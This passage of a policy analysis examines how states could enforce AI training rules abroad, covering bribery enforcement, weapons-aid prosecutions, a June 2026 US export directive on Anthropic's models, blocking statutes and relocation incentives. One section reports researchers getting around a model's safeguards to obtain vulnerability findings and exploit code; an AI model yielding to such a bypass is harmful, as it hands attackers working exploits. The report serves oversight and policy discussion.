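The best numbers on enforcement against conduct abroad come from the OECD, which has counted bribery cases since its convention took effect in 1999. By the end of 2014, 17 of the 41 parties had punished 361 people and 126 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. By the end of 2018, 23 of 44 parties had punished 615 people and 203 companies. The other 21 had punished nobody, though several had joined only recently.

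A few countries account for most of the cases. The OECD reported in 2014 that the United States had punished someone in 128 bribery schemes, Germany in 26 and South Korea in 11. No other party had done so in more than six. The anti-corruption group Transparency International put seven countries in its top category for enforcement in 2018 and only two, Switzerland and the United States, in 2022. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new American investigations, and the Justice Department resumed them that June with narrower priorities.

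The gap probably exists partly because a government that punishes its own companies for bribery helps their competitors win contracts. Governments would be tempted to under-enforce AI laws for the same reason. If country A stops its company's training run in country B, a rival from a laxer country may train the model instead.

In the 2014 study, companies had reported themselves in 31 per cent of cases, and another 13 per cent had come to light through mutual legal assistance. On average, 7.3 years passed between the last offence and the penalty. Under an AI law, a penalty that late might still deter other companies, but the model would be long obsolete and any harm already done.

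### Nationals who helped foreign programmes

The cases most like that of an engineer who trains a model abroad involve people who gave technical help to foreign governments or companies. The table lists three chemical weapons cases and two under American rules for US persons.

| Who | What they did | Law used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, a German | Helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta | Export and tax law | Five years in prison (1990) |
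| Nahum Manbar, an Israeli | Sold Iran materials and know-how for chemical weapons | Offences against state security | 16 years in prison (1998) |
| Frans van Anraat, a Dutchman | Sold Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas | War crimes law | 16 and a half years in prison after appeals (2009) |
| Virgil Griffith, an American | Gave technical advice on cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea | Sanctions law | 63 months in prison (2022), later reduced |
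| Marc Baier and Ryan Adams, both Americans, and Daniel Gericke, a former American citizen | Worked as hackers for a company in the United Arab Emirates | Arms export and computer crime law | $1.685 million in total, under an agreement to defer prosecution (2021) |

Van Anraat's case shows how long a host state can delay enforcement. In the 1980s he sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was released and went to Iraq, where he lived until the American invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in December 2004. Dutch prosecutors could draw on an old American customs investigation and the work of United Nations inspectors in Iraq, so they did not need evidence from Saddam Hussein's government.

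In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes under a 1952 Dutch statute on wartime offences, and acquitted him of complicity in genocide. Prosecutors could not have used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention because his sales of chemicals to Iraq ended in 1988, years before the convention existed.

The other two chemical weapons cases didn't rely on that convention either, because Germany's predated it and Israel has never ratified it. After the Libyan affair, Germany changed its weapons law to cover Germans who help make chemical weapons abroad. There seems to be no well-known prosecution anywhere under the convention's nationality clause. It is unclear from the record whether the clause deterred people, few people tried to violate it, or nobody looked very hard for violations.

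American rules for US persons have produced more cases, but the cases are still scattered. Besides those in the table, there are the nuclear assistance case against Szuhsiung Ho and the Treasury's fine on Amidi. There seems to be no public penalty yet under the 2022 chip clause, the closest to a rule on AI engineers.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government used nationality to decide who could use an AI model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

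Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It required a licence before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the department informs one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, Just Security reported, but it had never issued one this broad for AI models.

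Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

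The controls lasted 18 days. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Access returned on 1 July.

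No court decided whether the order was lawful, because Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The order depended on Commerce treating a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. But Commerce had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote use, according to Mayer Brown.

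Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that people can use enough of those answers to train a copy. An implementing statute could avoid this argument by naming remote access.

### What the directive says about nationality as a test

Nationality failed at once as a test for customers, because people sign up for online services with an email address, not a passport. R Street, an American think tank, notes that customers can disguise their location with a commercial VPN, and that nothing in the directive stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have checked identity documents, as banks do, but the directive took effect immediately, and the easiest way to be sure of excluding foreigners was to exclude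 everyone.

Because lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign under export law, a company would also need to know its customers' immigration status.

None of this is an argument against a nationality rule for developers. Such a rule would apply to a small number of companies, whose place of incorporation is usually public, and to employees whose identity papers their employer already holds. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that defence contractors, chip makers and universities have controlled foreign employees' access to sensitive technology for decades. They use written plans that specify who may see what, and apply for individual licences where necessary. Anthropic locked out its own foreign staff along with its customers, but with a few weeks' notice it could probably have sorted out its staff's access.

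Distinguishing people by citizenship would matter more in AI than in most industries because of who works at AI laboratories. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, so a statute that covered only citizens abroad could miss many of them once they left the country.

The directive is also weak evidence about enforcement abroad, because the US government didn't need to act in another country. Anthropic had its headquarters and much of its staff in the United States, so the government ordered a domestic company to stop, and the order also had effects in Canada and Europe. State A could use the same method against a company training in State B if the people who could shut down the run answered to managers in A. The June order did not test whether a state can stop a run when those people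 don't answer to managers in its territory.

### Is a rarely enforced law empty?

The convictions alone suggest that a statute on training abroad would change little. Prosecutions would be few and slow, and a handful of countries would bring most of them. A company could decide that having a frontier model today is worth a small risk of a fine years later.

Large companies, though, do not usually make that calculation, because they need bank accounts, staff, government contracts and export licences in A, and a public accusation can threaten all of these before any trial. Anthropic and ASML both acted without waiting to see whether the government would prosecute. Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day it arrived, although it disputed the facts and could have contested the law. ASML reacted just as quickly to the American chip clause in 2022.

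In both cases, however, officials could easily check compliance. Anthropic would have been caught within hours if it had kept selling Fable to foreigners. An unlicensed run on rented computers in B is harder to detect, so how well the threat deters companies depends on the size of the run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company would need a large data centre for months and a sizeable team, and would have to trust everyone involved to keep quiet. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP might pass unnoticed. The argument that large companies obey is therefore quite strong for frontier runs but much weaker for the smaller runs that the MIRI draft would also ban.

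It also assumes that A wants to enforce its law. The bribery figures suggest that many governments won't, at least against companies they regard as national assets. Only a few states are home to frontier developers, so it would matter little if most parties never brought a case. But if one of those few ignored its own companies' runs abroad, the other parties could not easily make up for it.

The rule is hardest to enforce against people and firms with nothing in A. A new company that owned one small cluster in B might have no other business that A could threaten. Individuals are vulnerable mainly when they come home. Griffith lived in Singapore, but American agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport. An engineer who settled in B and kept her money there could ignore A's law for as long as she stayed, as van Anraat did for fourteen years in Iraq. But she could not safely visit A, or any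 other country that had passed the same statute and was willing to extradite her.

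## What happens when two states' laws give opposite orders?

If a state applies its law to its nationals and companies abroad, a training run they conduct in another country is subject to both states' laws. The host state's law applies because of where the run takes place, and the home state's because of who conducts it. How much difficulty this causes the company depends on what each law requires.

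A company can often obey both laws. Suppose State B limits how much electricity a data centre may draw, and State A requires its companies to test large models for dangerous abilities. A company from A that rents computers in B can comply with both, though it will pay more than a local rival.

In the five cases set out earlier, state B permits a training run that state A forbids. The company can comply with both laws by not training, unless B orders the run, perhaps by taking over the cluster for a defence project.

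Lawyers call it a true conflict when one state requires what another forbids. In AI, the most likely source is a duty to disclose. Suppose state A requires its company to report what data it trained a model on, while state B forbids anyone to send data from B's data centres to a foreign government. If the company's training records are in B, it can't obey both laws.

Chinese developers may soon face this conflict in Europe. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information from the European Commission. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten of the requests concerned safety and about twenty concerned copyright and training data. (Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright group was therefore probably the total.) Article 36 of China's Data Security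 Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office counts as such a body.

The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that Chinese officials have considered bringing the transfer of protected AI technology under the country's national security law. A developer that explained its training methods to a foreign regulator might then commit a security offence.

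These developers could end the conflict by leaving the European market, but a company that A's law binds by nationality would have to reincorporate.

### Comity and compulsion

Courts sometimes limit the reach of their own law out of respect for another state's interests, a practice called comity. In *Hartford Fire*, the British reinsurers asked for comity because British law allowed the agreements that had hurt American insurers. Five of the nine justices refused because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. By that reasoning, a company that trained a model in B could not defend itself in A by showing that B had welcomed the training.

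Comity helps a defendant more when foreign law required the conduct. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices. China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their export prices, but the buyers won a judgment of about $147 million. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. The appeals court then examined the Chinese rules, found a true conflict with US law and ordered the case dismissed in 2021.

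A related defence, foreign state compulsion, excuses a person whom another state forced to act, normally on that state's own territory. The 1987 restatement expressed the same idea as a limit on governments, which generally may not require someone to do in another country what that country's law prohibits. A's ban on training is within this limit, but a duty to send secret data out of B may not be.

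Courts have still ordered disclosure. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers relied on a French law against sending commercial information abroad for foreign lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held that such a law does not remove an American court's power to order the evidence, although the court should weigh the foreign interest. Judges in later cases asked whether France ever enforced its law, and the best-known penalty was a €10,000 fine on one lawyer. A secrecy law that B never enforced would therefore be a poor excuse for withholding evidence.

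Regulators can be stricter than courts. Casares-Lauritsen points out in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that the penalty guidelines of the American sanctions and export control agencies do not recognise foreign compulsion as a defence.

An implementing statute could allow the defence only if the company asked B for an exemption and told A's regulator what it was holding back. A company that rents a data centre in B should probably lose the defence if it knew of the secrecy law when it signed the lease, because otherwise companies would choose B for its secrecy. A parent company has a better claim to the defence if its subsidiary was already running in B when B passed the law.

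### Two trials for one run

Suppose an engineer from A joins an unlicensed run in State C, a party to the treaty, and C imprisons her for a year. When she comes home, A may be able to try her again, because its statute covers nationals abroad.

Most legal systems forbid a second trial for the same offence, but the rule often doesn't cover trials in different countries. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the rule, but the UN committee that interprets the covenant applies it only to repeated trials within one state. In the United States, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble* (2019) that two sovereigns may each prosecute the same act. In Europe's Schengen countries, however, a final judgment in one country generally bars a second trial in another.

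States have a reason to allow a second trial. If a judgment in C always barred a trial in A, C could protect a valued engineer by convicting her and fining her ten dollars. The statute of the International Criminal Court bars a retrial after a national trial unless the purpose of the national trial was to shield the accused. An AI treaty could include the same rule and require A to deduct any penalty she had already served in C.

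### Blocking statutes

A host state can also deliberately create a true conflict by passing a blocking statute, which forbids people to comply with specified foreign laws.

The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and updated it in 2018 after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. It binds companies incorporated in the EU, so an American company's German subsidiary must disregard sanctions that its parent has to obey.

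The leading judgment on the regulation is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Telekom supplied telephone and internet lines to the German offices of an Iranian state bank, which had always paid on time. In November 2018, days after the American sanctions returned, Telekom cancelled every contract with immediate effect. A Hamburg court made it respect the notice periods, so Telekom cancelled again, this time with notice but without giving a reason. Telekom's group earned about half its turnover in the United States, while the German fine for obeying the sanctions was at most €500,000.

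According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply, and the bank could rely on the ban in a civil lawsuit. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it acted because of the sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The Court added that the ban must not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. That exception is most useful to companies that depend heavily on the American market, which are also the ones most likely to obey American law.

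China has built its own system since 2021, when its commerce ministry issued blocking rules and its legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Regulations of March 2025 specified, among other things, which assets the authorities may freeze under that law. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 834 on supply chains and Decree 835 on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the two decrees mainly as an expansion of existing tools.

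China's commerce ministry first used its 2021 rules on 2 May 2026, when it ordered people to disregard American sanctions on five refineries that had allegedly traded with Iran. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreigners in China.

The table compares the European regulation with the two Chinese instruments.

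| | EU Regulation 2271/96 | China's 2021 blocking rules | China's Decree 835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which foreign laws | Listed American laws on Cuba and Iran | Measures the commerce ministry finds unjustified, mainly limits on trade with third countries | Any measure the justice ministry finds improper |
| Way out | The Commission may authorise compliance to prevent serious damage | Application to the commerce ministry | Application to the justice ministry, for Chinese citizens and organisations |
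| Sanctions | Each member state sets them | Warnings, correction orders and fines | Fines, frozen assets, and limits on trade, travel and data |

Decree 835 is closest to the AI example, because China has already used it against requests for information. In May and August 2026 the justice ministry objected to the way EU officials had sought information from Chinese companies while investigating foreign subsidies to Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the retailer JD.com. It forbade anyone to help the officials. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains that the JD.com announcement tries only to limit the flow of information out of China, not to stop the EU's investigation itself. The announcement does not specify which requests go too far, so suppliers and banks have to guess. CMS knew of no case showing how the ministry handles exemption applications.

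The exemption would treat two of the earlier cases differently. Article 6, as translated in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), lets Chinese citizens and organisations apply for it. If B had the same law, A's subsidiary there could ask for permission to report to A, because it is a company of B. The company from A that only rents a data centre in B would have no explicit right to ask.

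### What companies in the middle have done

Telekom obeyed the state that could hurt it more and tried to say nothing about its motives. China's large banks have done something similar for years, with official tolerance. The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* reports, citing unnamed sources, that just before the May order the financial regulator had told lenders to suspend new credit to the same five refineries. One ministry therefore told companies to ignore the sanctions while another authority helped the banks avoid American penalties. A state may enforce a blocking statute less strictly than its text suggests, at least for companies it wants to protect.

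Other companies have asked one state for permission to comply with the other's orders. In 2024, because of American sanctions, a foreign customer withheld about $11.9 million from a Chinese marine contractor, and a court in Nanjing had one of the customer's ships seized. Casares-Lauritsen reports that the customer obtained an American licence to pay a guarantee into the Chinese court, and the parties settled.

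A company that goes further than the foreign law requires has the weakest position. A Singaporean carrier cited American export controls when it refused to deliver goods made by the Chinese camera manufacturer Hikvision, but those controls did not cover its customer, a Hikvision subsidiary in Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026), the Shanghai Maritime Court awarded damages and applied Chinese law, although the contract specified Singaporean law. Casares-Lauritsen doubts that any American rule required the carrier to send the cargo back. The AI statute should therefore state exactly what it requires, so that a company can show a court in B that it did only what A's law demanded.

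A pending lawsuit against two American banks will be a harder test. A Chinese company sued them over about $40 million that American rules required them to freeze.

The closest case to a subsidiary that trains AI models abroad is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, and a large factory in China. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, and a court in Amsterdam suspended its chief executive. China restricted exports from the factory. The Chinese unit then told its staff to follow local management instead of the Dutch head office, and the head office stopped sending it silicon wafers. Wingtech has since sued Dutch executives personally in China for about 8 billion yuan. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) reports that Wingtech is also seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in arbitration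 under an investment treaty.

The Nexperia case shows how a duty on parent companies can fail. If B's government backs the local managers, the parent's votes may have little effect, and its only option may be to cut off supplies.

Auditors can also be caught between conflicting laws. In August 2026 China banned dealings with the Responsible Business Alliance, an American body that audits many suppliers there, because it had supported American sanctions over Xinjiang. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) explains that foreign customers still expected those audits. A treaty that relied on a single private body to audit data centres would give B an easy target.

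### Clauses that could prevent the clash

The treaty could give priority to the host state if that state is a party. Once C had licensed a run on its territory, A would not require a second licence. This rule would cover both A's company renting computers in C and its subsidiary there, without anyone having to decide the subsidiary's nationality. For runs in B, which is not a party, A's law would still apply to A's own company and to the subsidiary's parent.

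The weakness is that C may have joined the treaty without passing a statute, as some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did. C's priority should therefore depend on having a law in force and lapse if C ignores a suspected violation. The 1951 agreement on NATO forces offers a workable model. When a soldier abroad breaks both countries' laws, one country has the first right to prosecute, but it must give "sympathetic consideration" to the other's request to take over.

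Deference to equivalent regulation leaves the decision to A. Its regulator would examine another country's rules and, if they achieved the same result, accept that country's licences. American regulators have treated some foreign swap dealers this way since 2013. This method can also help where priority cannot, such as when B has strict rules but has stayed outside the treaty for political reasons. A could then accept B's licence for both the rented data centre and the subsidiary.

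But A can also revoke its equivalence decision, or a court can annul it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two decisions that had accepted American data protection as adequate, in 2015 and 2020, and each time thousands of companies lost the legal basis for their transfers. A training licence granted under an equivalence decision should therefore stay valid until the training run ends.

A duty to consult is easier to negotiate. Article 4 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires parties with jurisdiction over the same offence to consult, if one of them asks, about who should prosecute. Prosecutors have used such contacts to divide cases. In January 2020 Airbus settled bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States on the same day for about €3.6 billion, of which France received about €2.1 billion.

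However, consultation doesn't determine which state must give way, and the Airbus settlement concerned conduct years in the past. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP can finish in under two weeks, so the clause would need a deadline of days or a rule that the run stops while the governments talk. B would have no duty to reply to A. It might still do so, because even Decree 835 provides in Article 4 that China and a foreign state with competing claims "may" settle them by treaty, diplomacy or consultation.

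The words "in conformity with international law" in the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot resolve a true conflict, because international law may permit both states' laws at once. They allow A to bind its company in a rented data centre, since nationality is a recognised basis for jurisdiction. They also give B an argument against any attempt to bind the subsidiary directly on the ground that its owners are from A.

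Two further clauses would deal with disclosure. Parties could promise not to use secrecy or blocking laws against each other's implementing statutes, much as the UN Convention against Corruption forbids parties to refuse legal assistance because of bank secrecy. For countries outside the treaty, A's statute could forbid its nationals to train AI models where local law prevents reporting, and require parent companies to keep the companies they control from doing so. A company could then obey both states by not training there. If B passed its secrecy law during a training run, A's statute should let the company stop and leave without penalty.

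### Would powerful states police the rest?

Many governments suspect that such clauses would mainly benefit the states with the largest markets and most active prosecutors. *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, accuses the United States of placing its domestic law above international law and violating the sovereign equality of states.

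The same suspicion exists outside China. In 2014 the French engineering company Alstom pleaded guilty to bribery in the United States and agreed to pay $772 million, a year after American agents had arrested one of its executives. The American company General Electric was buying Alstom's power business at the time, and some French politicians concluded that the prosecution had pushed Alstom to sell. That link remains disputed, but prosecuting an AI laboratory could easily raise the same suspicion if a foreign rival had friends in government.

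Defenders of a nationality clause can reply that it makes each state responsible for its own people. An American prosecutor would have to pursue American companies, not foreign ones. All parties would also have accepted the same rule in advance, whereas a single state imposed the sanctions that China and the EU block. China's stated objection fits this distinction. Global Times' *MOFCOM issues a ban* reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson objected to unilateral sanctions without United Nations authorisation or a basis in international law, and said that the May order did not affect China's international obligations.

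China also doesn't object in principle to laws that apply abroad. It is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to cover their nationals everywhere, and Article 4 of Decree 835 claims Chinese jurisdiction over foreign conduct with an "appropriate nexus" to China. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) describes Article 4 as the first provision in such regulations to expressly affirm this power.

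Bribery cases offer some support for the reply. In 2016 France set up an anti-corruption agency and made it easier to prosecute French nationals for bribery abroad. In the Airbus case four years later, France collected the largest share of the penalty. Once the home state enforced the common rule, it had a better claim than the United States to lead the case.

The reply fails for a state that never agreed to the rule. To B, a treaty among other countries is no different from a decision by one of them, and B's blocking statute could treat both alike. The same duties also affect countries unequally when a few countries own most of the laboratories, because those few decide which cases to bring. The risk of abuse is greatest if "national" includes any company that A's citizens own or control, since A could then use the treaty to direct companies that belong to B. Placing the duty on the parent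 company avoids this claim of authority over B's companies.

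## Would the rule keep training runs at home or drive companies out?

A company that dislikes a state's law on training can also leave. Supporters of a nationality rule expect it to make leaving pointless, or at least expensive. If State A's law applies only in its territory, a company from A can avoid the law by renting computers in State B. If the law also covers A's companies abroad, the company would have to incorporate elsewhere and persuade its key staff to move. If A adds a market-access rule, the company would also have to give up its customers in A.

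Opponents predict that A would lose a data centre under a territorial rule but keep the company, its researchers and its taxes, whereas under a nationality rule it would lose all of these, along with its authority over the company. Industry already makes a similar argument against ordinary regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes this argument, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and industry testimony about founders leaving for the United States or Dubai. Such warnings are weak evidence, because a company with no intention of moving has the same reason to issue them.

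### A model with invented numbers

A company leaves if complying costs more than leaving, that is, if C > M + P + R. C is the cost of complying, M is the cost of moving, P is the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) and R is the profit it would lose in A.

All the numbers below are invented. They are in millions of dollars over three years, for one company from A.

- Complying with the licensing rule costs 400.
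- Moving the computing to B costs 250.
- Moving the incorporation and the key staff costs another 900, mostly to pay people to move and to replace those who refuse.
- The fine for an unlicensed run abroad is 3,000.
- The customers in A are worth 2,000.

The company can leave openly and take whatever steps are needed to put itself beyond the law's reach. Or it can move only the computing, hide the training run and otherwise operate as before, in which case it pays the fine and loses its customers only if A finds out. The table shows what each choice costs.

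| Rules in A | Leaving openly | Hiding the run, 20% chance of discovery | Hiding the run, 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial only | 250 | No need to hide | No need to hide |
| Territorial and nationality | 1,150 | 850 | 1,750 |
| Territorial and market | 2,250 | 650 | 1,250 |
| All three | 3,150 | 1,250 | 2,750 |

For example, under all three rules a company with a 20 per cent chance of discovery pays 250 to move its computers and loses 5,000 if discovered, so hiding the run costs 1,250 on average.

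If compliance costs 400, the company moves its computing under the territorial rule and complies under every other rule. The result under the territorial rule depends only on the 400 and the 250.

Suppose instead that compliance costs the company 1,000, perhaps because the regulator takes months to decide and a rival launches first. If A discovers one hidden run in five, adding only the nationality rule or only the market rule won't stop the company from hiding its run. It complies only if A has all three rules. If A discovers half of hidden runs, adding either rule is enough to make the company comply. The result therefore depends on the chance of discovery, which A can raise by paying whistleblowers or checking chip records, without changing the statute's reach.

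The opponents are right if compliance costs 1,500 and A discovers half of all hidden runs. Under the nationality rule, the company's cheapest choice is then to leave openly for 1,150, taking its incorporation and staff with it. A higher fine would not change this, because A can't fine a company for what it does after it has left. Adding the market rule would help, because it still applies to a company that leaves A but sells there. With all three rules, the cheapest way to avoid complying costs 2,750, so the company complies.

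That last result depends on the size of A's market. If the customers in A were worth 200 instead of 2,000, leaving openly would cost the company 1,350 even with all three rules, and it would leave. A small state probably can't keep a determined company from leaving by itself. No state in the table can do so either if the treaty bans the run outright and the model would have earned 4,000, because the lost profit is then part of the cost of complying.

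The model also covers only companies that already exist. A founder who has not yet hired anyone pays almost none of the 900, so a nationality rule might affect where new laboratories start more than where existing ones move. This effect would be hard to observe, because founders who decide against starting a company in A don't usually announce it.

### Where frontier training happens

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though some of their machines are abroad.

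China is the only other large developer. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database. That figure is based on the developer's country, not the location of the computers, so a Chinese model trained in Malaysia counts as Chinese. China's sites are much smaller than the American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

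An American company that wanted the very largest clusters would therefore find few places to go today. But how hard it is to move depends heavily on the treaty's threshold. A company could rent enough chips in many countries for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the MIRI limit would be much easier to escape than a limit of 10²⁶.

Electricity gives companies a reason to build abroad regardless of the law. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection in the United States. In the United Arab Emirates, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others, as the first phase of a campus planned for up to five gigawatts. The first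 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, that would power roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could in principle reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week.

Training in the Gulf has drawbacks, however. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in September Reuters reported that the government was splitting the five-gigawatt plan into smaller sites, some of them underground. The National points out that large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so spreading them across sites could slow the runs. Everything after the first phase is still a plan. The chips come from American suppliers, so a company that moved its training to Abu Dhabi would still depend on American export licences.

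### Renting restricted chips abroad

An American law has already led Chinese developers to move a good deal of training abroad. The United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It later extended the ban to companies anywhere with a parent in China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. But the rule didn't clearly cover renting time on chips owned by others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand fell in China and rose in its neighbours, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of these chips.

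In August 2026 people in the data centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies now trained their models abroad and ran the finished ones at home, where less powerful chips were enough. The article, republished as Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, adds that this was mostly legal and reports that contracted data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand, a claim that is so far unproven. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third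 a year later.

This is fairly strong evidence that computing can move within two or three years when the law gives companies a reason to move it, but much weaker evidence that companies move to escape their own state's rules. China didn't forbid these runs at home, and the developers went abroad because they lacked chips. They also mostly kept their head offices and engineers where they were, since a team in Beijing can operate a cluster in Johor over the internet. Manus, a developer of AI agents founded in China, did move its headquarters and some of its staff to Singapore in 2025, but it builds its products on other companies' models, so it had comparatively little to move.

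The United States tried to close the rental route in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explain how the new section 744.24 works.

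1. Anyone who supplies advanced chips must consider who will use them. If the supplier knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with a parent in China or another listed country, it needs a licence. The amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, which works out at about 760 H100 chips.
2. The supplier has to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers' owners. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before it ships.
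3. If a data centre that already has the chips later starts renting them to such customers, it needs a licence too.
4. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but not if the user is headquartered in the United States or has a parent company that is.

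Some Chinese companies had expected a rule like this. In the days before it appeared, they were contacting data centres abroad to reserve capacity, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. About a week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told the companies that build its servers to stop shipping to four Southeast Asian countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computing to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) described the halt as temporary, so its lasting effect is unclear.

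ByteDance is not a US company and Johor is not US territory, but the United States could still interrupt the business within days because its export law covered the chips. Its authority is open to challenge, though, for much the same reason as the June order on Anthropic's models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed the bill on remote use, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The House passed the bill in January, but the Senate has not voted on it.

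### What pollution studies say about territorial rules

Economists have studied for decades whether factories move to places with weaker environmental laws, called pollution havens. Environmental laws are nearly all territorial, so these studies are relevant to the prediction that a company under a territorial rule will move the activity elsewhere.

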